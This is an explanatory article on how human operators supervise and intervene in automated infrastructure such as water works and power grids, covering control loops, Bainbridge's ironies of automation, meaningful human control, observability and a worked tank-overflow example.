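# Human intervention in automated infrastructure whose state is only partly known

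## What does an operator of an automated system do?

An operator is responsible for supervising a running system and can change what it does. Power grids, water works, chemical plants and large computing services run mostly on automatic control. Machines open valves, balance generators and restart failed servers without anyone watching each action, but people are still accountable for the result. Operators work mainly from screens and rarely see the pipe, turbine or server itself, and what the screens show may be late, incomplete or wrong. To intervene usefully, an operator needs accurate information or a way to check what the screens show, enough time, practised skill, working controls, and the authority to use them.

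The basic unit of automation is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property. A controller uses the measurement and a target value, called the set point, to determine what command to send to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, which changes the process. These loops run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. The operator works outside them, monitoring the process on a screen and entering new set points. Where equipment is spread across a region, as in water distribution or electricity transmission, a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system collects readings from the field sites by radio, cable, telephone line or satellite, displays them in one control centre and sends commands back.

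Engineers call the operator's role supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, explains the term by analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict definition, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop through its sensors and actuators. The simplest case in the report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing. In larger systems, the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from this for the next plan.

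One reason to keep a human operator is to handle situations outside the routine. Sheridan and Hennessy reported in 1984 that people were commonly believed to handle these far better than any computer, partly because nobody could write down the equations or criteria for such cases. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out many steps without an instruction for each, have weakened this reason because they are designed to be flexible. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, because of this flexibility, nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures beforehand, so somebody has to judge its actions while it runs.

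### State and reported state

The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how the system will behave. The reported state is the state as given by displays, alarms, logs or an AI agent. The two can differ, and the example of a storage tank at a water works shows how much that matters.

A tank holds up to 1,000 cubic metres, and its gauge reads 700. One meter shows 120 cubic metres an hour flowing in, and another shows 100 flowing out. At those rates, the volume rises by 20 cubic metres an hour, and the remaining 300 cubic metres will fill in 300 / 20 = 15 hours. But if the outlet valve has stuck shut while the outflow meter still shows 100, the volume rises by the full 120 cubic metres an hour, and the tank will be full in 300 / 120 = 2.5 hours.

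The gauge reading of 700 may be correct, but the tank's future also depends on its valve positions, so two tanks with the same volume and different valve positions will behave differently. One wrong reading out of three makes the overflow look six times as far off as it is. An operator who decides to deal with the tank at the end of the shift, in eight hours, has made a sensible plan based on the reported state, but the tank will overflow before then and flood the site.

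An operator may not discover such an error during ordinary work. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in a complex system at once, and always sees and acts through the computer. Much then depends on how far the operator trusts the system, including its reports on its own performance. An operator who trusts the instruments too little spends the shift checking them and might do better running the process by hand, while one who trusts them too much does not question the frozen meter. NIST's list of possible incidents also includes deliberate deception, in which an attacker sends operators false information to hide a change or provoke a harmful response.

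### In the loop and on the loop

Designers can put a human operator in the loop or on the loop. An operator in the loop must approve an action before the system can take it. For example, a tank's controller might propose opening a relief valve and wait for the operator to click. An operator on the loop supervises while the system acts by itself, and can interrupt it. In that case, the controller would open the valve and offer a cancel button.

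When the operator is asleep, overloaded or cut off from the network, a controller that needs approval does nothing, while one that acts unless the operator objects goes ahead. Which is safer depends on whether the action or the delay does more harm. For a relief valve on a filling tank, the delay probably does more harm.

The same distinction appears in a scale that the human-factors researchers Endsley and Kiris drew up in 1995. MITRE, a US research organisation, summarises it in a paper on automation in aviation. The scale has five levels: the person decides and acts unaided; the system makes suggestions; the system decides and acts, but the person must agree; the system decides and acts, and the person can only veto; and the system decides and acts alone. The third and fourth levels correspond to "in the loop" and "on the loop".

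The phrase "human in the loop" is used more loosely elsewhere. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to separate traditions in aviation, where the person is meant to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the action, and in machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. Somebody who labels training data is in the loop in the machine-learning sense but has no power to stop the system. Even in the strict sense, the phrase describes only where the person sits in the process. An operator who approves the controller's proposal after reading the same frozen meter adds no information, and whether that approval counts as meaningful human control is a separate question.

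### The five steps of an intervention

To intervene successfully, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, judge what it is, choose an action, carry it out, and confirm that it worked. The nearest published basis for this sequence is NUREG-2114 (2016), in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed thousands of papers and reports to explain why control-room crews make errors. The review divides a crew's work into detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork, and includes checking the outcome as the last part of acting. Where the reported state may be false, that check should be a separate step, because a valve may not move even after the control room has sent the command.

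An operator notices a problem only if a sign of it reaches them and they have attention to spare. According to the Commission's review, people miss signals when too many arrive at once or when a signal does not stand out. The stuck outlet is an example of the second. No alarm sounds, because every reading is within its normal range. The only sign on the screen is a level that rises faster than the flows imply, which can be noticed only if the gauge still works and somebody compares the level with the flows.

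After noticing that the level is rising fast, the operator has to work out why. The outlet may have shut, the inflow meter may be reading low, or the gauge may have drifted. To judge between these explanations, the operator needs to know how the tank behaves and have evidence independent of the instrument in doubt. The Commission's review draws on the psychologist Gary Klein's data-frame theory, which holds that people fit what they see into an existing account of the situation, called a frame, which then guides what they look at next. For example, an operator who assumes the gauge is faulty again may never check the outlet.

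To choose an action, the operator needs a set of options, some idea of the harm each could do if the judgement is wrong, and the authority to pick one. The operator could close the inlet, open a second outlet, send a technician to the valve or wait for more evidence. Closing the inlet protects the tank but may cause problems upstream for whoever is pumping the water. Procedures narrow the choice, and nuclear crews rely on them heavily, but according to the review, some situations arise that no procedure covers.

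To act, an operator needs a working control and must know how to use it. People at this stage make slips, in which they do something they didn't intend while carrying out a practised action, and lapses, in which they forget a step or take it at the wrong time. Equipment can also fail. For example, the command to close the inlet may not arrive if it travels over the same network as the bad reading.

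Finally, the operator confirms that a command worked, which requires a reading that responds to the physical effect. A valve symbol that turns from green to red may show only that the computer sent the command. A level that stops rising is better evidence that the valve closed, if the gauge is working.

The Commission's review describes crews working on several of these steps at once and returning to earlier ones, as when an action produces an unexpected result and they have to reconsider what was wrong. Every step depends on teamwork, since the person who notices a problem may not have the authority to choose a response. The review covers only trained nuclear crews dealing with events inside the plant while the reactor is at power, so its details are less certain to apply to two people on a night shift at a water company. In both settings, however, the steps share one time limit. Noticing,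 judging, choosing, acting and seeing the effect must all fit into the tank's 2.5 hours, though the display indicates 15.

Automation can take over much of this. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four classes of function that a machine can perform: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. These match the first four steps fairly closely. The paper also warns that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already based an argument on this point.

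### Bainbridge's ironies

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, which investigators partly blamed on operator error, led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing human operators from such systems. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), gives this as the background to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the short paper that became the classic reply. Bainbridge wrote chiefly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define it more sharply as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

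Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. Designers make mistakes too, and the operator has to deal with the results. The operator is also left with every task the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection of mostly difficult jobs with little support for any of them. The operator monitors the system in normal running and must take over, or call someone who can, when something goes wrong.

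An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. The sense of how much to adjust and when fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. When an operator has to take over, something has probably failed and the process needs unusual handling, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

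Operators' knowledge also fades without use. People easily retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, whom a later generation could not replace. A shorter-lived kind of knowledge is the operator's running picture of what the process is doing now. Manual operators would arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who must take over immediately has to act on minimal information.

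Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms must therefore detect abnormal conditions, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they will notice, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Checking the computer's decisions is even harder. Bainbridge called the human monitor's job impossible because nobody can verify decisions in real time if the computer makes them faster than a person can and considers more factors.

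Good automation can even hide the fault. Suppose the tank springs a leak while a controller is holding its level at 700. The controller opens the inlet a little further, the level stays put, and the operator sees a steady 700 until the inlet is fully open and the level begins to drop. Bainbridge called this "camouflage". To counter it, she said automatic systems "should fail obviously" and should monitor the variables they control for unusual movements.

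"Ironies of Automation" also proposes practical remedies. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that isn't possible, they need simulator training, which should teach general strategies rather than specific responses because no simulator can rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. The paper recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, it recommends not building the plant. The paper also recognises that automation can help operators. It cites flight-simulator work in which an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit, and some pilots planned further ahead in an emergency because the autopilot had freed them to think. The final irony it describes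 is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

The paper's evidence is limited. Bainbridge reasoned from a handful of studies and from plant experience, and did not measure how much worse a monitoring operator performs when taking over, which would require experiments. Her argument is strongest for plants that have run smoothly for years and weaker where alarms are frequent, since those operators get practice during the day, as she acknowledged.

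Later work supports the premise that skills fade with disuse. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research in which cognitive and accuracy-based skills decayed faster than physical ones. If the same holds in control rooms, operators lose the ability to recognise that the outlet has shut sooner than they lose the ability to close the inlet. Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents, and argue that long use of such systems weakens the critical thinking that supervision requires. Much of their evidence comes from writing and programming, where a wrong judgement seldom has immediate physical consequences.

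## What makes human control meaningful?

An operator who reads the same frozen meter as the tank controller and then approves the controller's proposal has the final say, but the outcome would have been the same without the operator. The term "meaningful human control" distinguishes real control from this kind of approval. A system is under meaningful human control when its behaviour responds to human reasons and can be traced to people able to bear responsibility for it.

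The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. By 2014, it was a central theme of United Nations talks on these weapons. Critics feared that robots could not reliably tell civilians from fighters, and some held that a machine should never decide whether a person lives or dies, however well it performs. They also worried about a "responsibility gap", in which a weapon kills unlawfully and nobody had enough control over it to deserve the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, found wide support for the principle but no detailed theory of what it meant, so engineers did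 not know what to design.

People now use the term "meaningful human control" in many contexts besides weapons, as Veluwenkamp noted in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022). Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, apply it to oil and gas, transport and remote operations. They define it as people's ability to control a system so as to avoid accidents, within the limits of human abilities. The weapons debate concentrated on who decides to attack, but a tank at a water works can overflow without anyone making a decision, so control there also depends on someone noticing in time. Johnsen and Park observed that people in a crisis can take ten minutes to see what is happening, understand it and act correctly.

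### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it, so the process does not respond to that reason. After brainwashing, a person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to people and machines acting together and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

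Tracking requires a system's behaviour to change with the relevant human reasons and with the facts that bear on them. The test, adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is to ask what the system would do if the facts were different. For example, one image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

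At the water works, one relevant reason is that nobody wants the site to flood. Suppose the controller predicts the tank's level from the two flow meters, and the outflow meter has frozen at 100 cubic metres an hour. The controller works as long as the outlet is passing 100. If the outlet were shut, the meter would still show 100 and the controller would do the same thing, so it fails the tracking test even when nothing goes wrong. The operator's belief that the outlet is open fails too. It is usually true, but the operator would hold it even if the outlet were shut, so on Nozick's account it is not knowledge. A controller that compared the level's actual rise with the predicted one would pass the test for this fault, because with the outlet shut the volume would rise by 120 cubic metres an hour instead of the predicted 20.

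The reasons that a system tracks can be those of designers, regulators or lawmakers rather than the operator on shift, so a controller that rejects a command to overfill the tank may still be under meaningful human control. Such control does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander is to blame.

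Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, and a commander who accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Neither the programmers nor the commander meets this condition. Something similar could easily happen at a water works. The engineer who installed the controller might know that it relies on the outflow meter but consider flooding the operator's responsibility, while the operator accepts that responsibility but wrongly thinks the controller would detect a stuck valve.

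People can also be responsible for an outcome they could no longer prevent, because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. A pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will allow the right action in an emergency, and designers should make that check possible. By the same reasoning, an operator who skips a test of the outflow meter at the start of a shift may be responsible for a later overflow, even if by then they could not have foreseen it, whereas an operator whose plant offers no such test is not.

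The account does not specify how responsive a system must be or whose reasons count, since both depend on the setting. It describes a whole arrangement of people and machines, and gives less detail about what one person needs in order to intervene in the middle of the night.

### What the person in charge needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing and take its main purpose to be reducing risk. In their view, a person needs only four things to oversee a system effectively: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

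Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does an override that everyone else ignores. An unattractive option is still real. For example, closing the tank's inlet may annoy whoever is pumping the water, but it stops the tank filling.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. An operator who cannot tell whether the outlet has shut or the inflow meter is reading low may still know enough to close the inlet.

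People have self-control if they can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion or a dull job can remove it. Sterz and colleagues consider someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. An operator whose attention lapses after half an hour, the limit Bainbridge gives, would also have lost self-control in this sense, through no fault of their own.

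Fitting intentions are a willingness to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other interests. Employers can weaken these intentions without meaning to. Someone who must report every override, and expects trouble justifying it, may choose not to override a bad decision.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. They summarize their position as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". If this is right, an operator who wanted to prevent the flood but could not was not morally responsible for it. The formula does not fit well with the case of the operator who skipped the meter test, who lacked the knowledge when it mattered but could have had it. Tracing handles that case better because it takes earlier choices into account. Sterz and colleagues are also deliberately vague about how much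 power or knowledge is sufficient for the four conditions, and they leave open how a plant would set the threshold.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns these conditions into a framework that divides oversight into monitoring, which supplies the knowledge, and intervention, which uses the power. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available in time and the operator detects it and interprets it correctly. With the stuck outlet, the information is on the screen, so monitoring would fail at detection or interpretation. Intervention depends on the operator's capability, which includes authority, skill and willingness, and on whether a suitable action is feasible at that moment. A trainee who is not allowed to touch the inlet lacks capability. If the valve's motor has burnt out, closing it remotely is not feasible for anyone.

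The framework also distinguishes three aims of oversight, each more demanding than the one before. In a handover, the operator takes over when the automation fails or reaches its limits, for example when the tank's controller reports that its readings conflict. Error detection is harder because the operator has to find a fault that the controller may not report. Synergy requires the operator to correct the controller when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, so that the two together do better than either alone. An operator who closed the inlet at every odd reading would catch the stuck outlet but might keep interrupting the water supply.

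*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of people and AI performed significantly worse, overall, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the person and improved it where the AI was not. This suggests that as a plant's automation improves, its operators' corrections may begin to make the results worse.

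Gaube and colleagues assign some of the oversight to people other than the person watching the screen. Developers can look for patterns over weeks, such as outflow meters that freeze at several sites, and compliance officers can order changes. They applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, using the template revealed that two people shared the oversight and that neither might take responsibility. These trials tested whether the template was practical, not whether it reduced harm.

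### Does control require understanding?

"Knowing enough" can mean knowing how a system works inside, what state it is in now, or what one's action will do. An operator can know one of these without the others, and different interventions need different combinations.

Sterz and colleagues count it as effective oversight when a supervisor sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. The supervisor may not know how the robot plans its movements, but can see where the arm and the worker are and knows that the button stops the arm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a similar case that falls short of meaningful control, in which a person's whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. Both people act without deliberating, but the supervisor sees the danger itself, while the other person sees only the light and would push the button even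 if the light came on by mistake.

Knowing what a control does is little help to an operator who is wrong about the system's state. During the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve jammed open and the reactor's cooling water drained away. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains that the operators had to infer the amount of water from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water, so they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. They knew what the switch would do to the pumps but misjudged its effect on the reactor.

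Knowing how the automation works internally seems to matter less for a single intervention than for supervising the system afterwards. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) discusses a self-parking car that is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree. Herrmann argues that the driver, who can simply take over, should still know whether the car is unable to recognise such ground or merely has a dirty camera. To stop the car this once, the driver seems to need only a view of the tree and a working brake. Afterwards, a driver who knows that the car cannot recognise such ground will watch for it at every tree, whereas a dirty camera needs cleaning and casts doubt on whatever else the car uses it for.

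The automation's inner workings also matter when it reacts to the intervention. Suppose the operator closes the tank's inlet by hand while the controller is still set to maintain a fixed inflow. The controller will treat the closed valve as a disturbance and open it again. The operator needs to know this to predict what closing the valve will achieve, but doesn't need to know the controller's code.

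Sometimes an operator can find out what an action does by trying it. In another of Herrmann's examples, a maintenance system warns that a pump needs replacing because its pressure is fluctuating. The operator can keep a spare ready and let the pump run to see whether it fails, or raise the warning threshold and check whether the new setting would still have caught past failures. Neither test requires knowing how the system makes its predictions. But such experiments are sensible only when a wrong guess would do little harm, as with the pump when a spare is ready. Testing a theory about the tank's outlet is not sensible if a wrong guess would let the tank overflow.

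An operator needs to know what an action will do, and enough about the system's current state to predict this correctly. They need to know how the system works internally only where the prediction depends on it. A designer or maintenance engineer can know the rest, provided that the operator can reach them in time.

### Intervening without constant watching

Herrmann's main proposal is a design principle called intervenability. People should be able to step in occasionally and temporarily, without having to monitor the automation in detail. If they have to correct it repeatedly, the owner should reconfigure or replace it. Intervenability doesn't require the sustained attention that Bainbridge thought impossible, and it suits a person responsible for many automated processes at once.

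An intervention in this sense differs from an emergency stop because the automation stays active in the background and can resume. Herrmann illustrates this with the brake assistant in lorries. When a car joins a motorway just ahead, the assistant may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time, after which it would resume and signal that it had. People hesitate to use an emergency stop because it can require a costly restart. They might act earlier if they could intervene reversibly and without that expense.

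Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they require. Pausing a process is the easiest. Taking over the controls or changing one decision comes next, followed by altering the data or rules for the current case, and then trying a change to see what happens. The most demanding interventions take effect in the future or affect several connected processes. The interface should show the operator when an intervention begins and ends, let them undo it, and record it so that repeated interventions of the same kind prompt a permanent change.

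Automatic resumption could be dangerous at the water works. An operator who notices the problem after two hours, when the tank holds 700 + 2 × 120 = 940 cubic metres, might pause the inflow for an hour while a technician drives to the site. If the technician is late and the inflow resumes at 120 cubic metres an hour with the outlet still shut, the remaining 60 cubic metres of capacity will fill in half an hour. It would be safer to pause the inflow until somebody has confirmed that the outlet is open. Occasional intervention also depends on something prompting the operator to look. The stuck outlet triggers no alarm, so without scheduled checks or automatic comparison of the readings, the operator may never know to pause the inflow.

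Nobody has yet tested the principle properly. Herrmann found individual examples, such as a heating system's party mode, but no complete interface of this kind. Herrmann derived the six levels by reasoning from a psychological theory of action. Laboratory experiments would be difficult because the problems that call for intervention are rare and hard to anticipate.

### Blame without power

Putting a person in charge of an automated system can amount to deciding in advance whom to blame. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility for a system's failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

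Three Mile Island is one of Elish's main examples. Less than two weeks after the accident, a headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But designers had given them a misleading control room, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe that later clogged and started the accident. Blaming only the operators overlooks these designers and managers, who had at least as much control.

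Under the definition by Sterz and colleagues, operators who lacked power or knowledge were not morally responsible, and an employer can use its four conditions to find out what is missing before appointing anyone. But the definition does not bind newspapers or prosecutors, and it may not match how operators see themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. These are the participants' own perceptions, whereas Elish is concerned with other people's judgements. An operator could feel that nothing they did had mattered and still be publicly blamed for the accident.

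Johnsen and Park suggest a more practical remedy. They would treat "human error" as the start of an investigation, which would go on to examine the design, the organisation and the regulator. They recommend the approach of European aviation law, which protects front-line staff from punishment for mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence. This would not give powerless operators any control, but it makes it harder for employers to shift blame onto them. The objection therefore counts strongly against nominal oversight, but much less against oversight by people who can act.

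### What the loop leaves out

Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop". They call its loose use "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", because it makes a system sound safe without describing what the person does. They distinguish an information loop, which keeps somebody informed, from a control loop, in which a decision returns to the equipment and changes what it does. A colleague who asks to be "kept in the loop" wants only information, so "human in the loop" can suggest control where a person only receives reports.

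Wilson and colleagues argue that most AI decision systems have no loop in the strict sense, since the decision does not flow back to the sources of the information. In infrastructure it does. When an operator changes a set point, the valve moves and the level responds, and they use a circuit of this kind as an example of a real human-in-the-loop system. Their criticism applies more to AI that recommends maintenance or purchases, where a clerk may approve an order and never learn whether the pump would have failed. Wherever the phrase "human in the loop" appears, they recommend asking what effect the person has and whether there is evidence for it. A plant's managers could answer by counting how often operators override the automation and how often those overrides turn out to be right.

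### When a system may not need a human

Adding a person can also defeat the purpose of automating. *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (Albrecht, Braun et al., 2025) argues that meaningful control requires an operator to be significantly involved in the system's decisions and expert enough to evaluate them. Such involvement is difficult with underwater vehicles because water absorbs radio waves, cables have limited range, and acoustic signals arrive late. If the owner still requires approval, either the vehicle waits and loses much of its usefulness, or the operator approves every request. Speed is a separate objection that would apply even with a perfect connection.

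In an earlier conference version of the paper, Albrecht and colleagues go further, arguing that if engineers can clearly demonstrate that a highly autonomous vehicle is safe enough, and the task raises no special ethical concerns, it is hard to say what objection remains to running it without a human. Extensive testing and strict governance can then replace direct control. But for uses such as weapons, where a responsibility gap would be unacceptable however safe the system is, they would give up full autonomy and use AI only to support human decisions.

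Three Mile Island gives some support to the argument that operators should not override automation shown to be safe, since the emergency pumps were running until people turned them off. But safety tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include. A tank controller that works perfectly with accurate meters may still fail when a meter freezes. An operator may be the only protection against a fault missing from the tests, but can help only with an independent way to discover it.

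Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Albrecht and colleagues think that control is meaningful only when a person is close to the individual decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree because a system can track human reasons and be traced back to responsible people even if nobody is present when it acts. For example, a float can mechanically open a relief valve when a tank is nearly full. Requiring an operator's approval would add delay, and an operator misled by the display might refuse. Albrecht and colleagues would consider the valve acceptable but not under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could say that it is, provided that whoever chose the float understands when the valve will open and accepts responsibility for where the water goes.

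## Why can operators not see the whole state of a system?

An operator whose instruments are all accurate may still be unable to work out the state of a system, because the instruments may not measure enough of it. Control engineers call a system observable if someone can work out its full state from its measurements over a period of time and the commands it received. The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept, and a short calculation shows whether a given set of sensors is sufficient. In control rooms, sensors and alarms also fail, and people misread them.

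### The rank test

The calculation applies to linear systems, in which the next value of each quantity is a weighted sum of the present values and the commands:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x is the state (a list of n numbers), u is the list of commands, and y is the list of measurements. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the commands change it, and C what the sensors measure. The operator knows the commands and can subtract their effect, so the test does not use B.

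After that subtraction, the first measurement equals Cx, where x is the starting state. One step later the state is Ax, so the measurement equals CAx, and the next equals CA²x. Each measurement gives another equation for the same unknown x. Stacking the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix. Its rank is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a combination of the others. According to lecture notes from the University of Texas at Arlington, the system is observable if and only if this rank is n. Further measurements cannot raise the rank, because Aⁿ is a combination of the lower powers of A.

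Suppose the tank at the water works has a gauge but no flow meters. Its state consists of three numbers: volume, inflow and outflow. If the flows are steady and each step lasts an hour, the next volume is the present volume plus the inflow minus the outflow, and the flows stay the same. The rows of A are therefore (1, 1, −1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Only the volume is on the gauge, so C is (1, 0, 0), and multiplying by A once and then twice gives the rest of the observability matrix:

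| Row | Volume | Inflow | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CA | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| CA² | 1 | 2 | −2 |

The last row is twice the middle row minus the first, so the rank is 2 and the system is not observable. The first reading gives the volume, the second gives the net flow, and the third only confirms the net flow. With the outlet shut and 120 cubic metres an hour flowing in, hourly readings would be 700, 820 and 940. They would be the same with 220 flowing in and 100 flowing out, because adding the same amount to both flows does not change the net flow.

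When a system is unobservable, the operator needs another measurement to determine its state, because software cannot recover the state from the existing commands and measurements. *Observability and state estimation*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by the engineer Stephen Boyd, proves that "no signal processing of any kind" can do this.

For some decisions, though, part of the state is enough. *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests* (2024) discusses this weaker property, called functional observability. The operator can predict the overflow without a flow meter because the time until the tank is full depends only on its volume and net flow, and they can get both from the gauge. But they cannot tell whether to send the technician to the inlet or the outlet.

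One flow meter solves the problem. A meter on the inlet adds the row (0, 1, 0) to C, and the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, −1) are independent, so the rank is 3. If the meter reads 120 and the volume is also rising by 120 an hour, nothing is flowing out. A meter on the outlet would work as well, as long as it was accurate. If the outlet meter had frozen at 100, the technician would calculate an inflow of 220 and go to the wrong valve.

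The rank test assumes that the readings are accurate and that the matrices describe the plant correctly. If the tank leaked, an operator using the gauge and the inlet meter would count the leak as outflow. With a third instrument, the readings can contradict one another. Engineers use state estimates and residuals to detect such contradictions and find bad data.

### How long it takes to see

Observability also depends on the timing of measurements. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a particle that swings back and forth at a known frequency while a sensor records only its position. One reading leaves its velocity unknown. A second reading usually determines it, but not if the readings are exactly half a cycle apart. The particle is then always the same distance from the center on the opposite side, whatever its velocity was, and further readings at that interval add no information.

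Measurement errors cause a more common delay. Suppose each reading of the tank's gauge can be wrong by up to 10 cubic metres in either direction, so the difference between two readings can be wrong by up to 20. The operator wants to know whether the volume is rising by the normal 20 cubic metres an hour or by 120. After ten minutes, the true rise is about 3 cubic metres in the first case and 20 in the second, and an error of 20 could hide the difference. To be certain, the operator must wait until the two possible rises differ by more than 40 cubic metres, which takes 24 minutes (40 / 100 of an hour), about a sixth of the 2.5 hours available. The rank test gives the same result for a precise gauge and a poor one, but the operator with the poor gauge has less time left to act.

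### Equipment that nobody measures

An operator's view of a system can be incomplete because data are missing, because data are wrong, or because the operator cannot interpret correct data. These problems need different remedies. For example, a new sensor can supply missing data, but it may further overload an operator who already gets more alarms than they can read.

Rooftop solar power is a large source of missing data. About a third of Australian homes have it, and at times it supplies more than half of the grid's energy needs. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the grid in the country's east and south. It does not monitor most of these panels in real time and cannot control them even in an emergency, according to its paper *Supporting secure operation with high levels of distributed resources* (2024).

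AEMO can measure the demand left for large generators after rooftop panels have met part of it. This figure fell to a record −205 megawatts in South Australia on 19 October 2024, according to Panicciari, Curtis and Grantham in *Enhanced tools necessary for managing a high distributed solar photovoltaic electricity system*. The panels were producing more than the whole state was using, and the surplus flowed to Victoria. Like the tank's gauge, the figure gives the difference between two flows, so high consumption on a sunny day can look the same as low consumption on a cloudy one.

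Two days earlier, clouds had cleared over Adelaide, and in half an hour rooftop solar output rose by 781 megawatts while demand on the large generators fell by 598. If both figures are right, consumption rose by 781 − 598 = 183 megawatts. But the solar figure is an estimate, which AEMO calls an "estimated actual", so the operator cannot tell from measured demand alone how much of the 183 megawatts was extra consumption and how much was error in the estimate. The operator needs to know the solar output because other generators must have enough spare capacity to replace it quickly when the clouds return.

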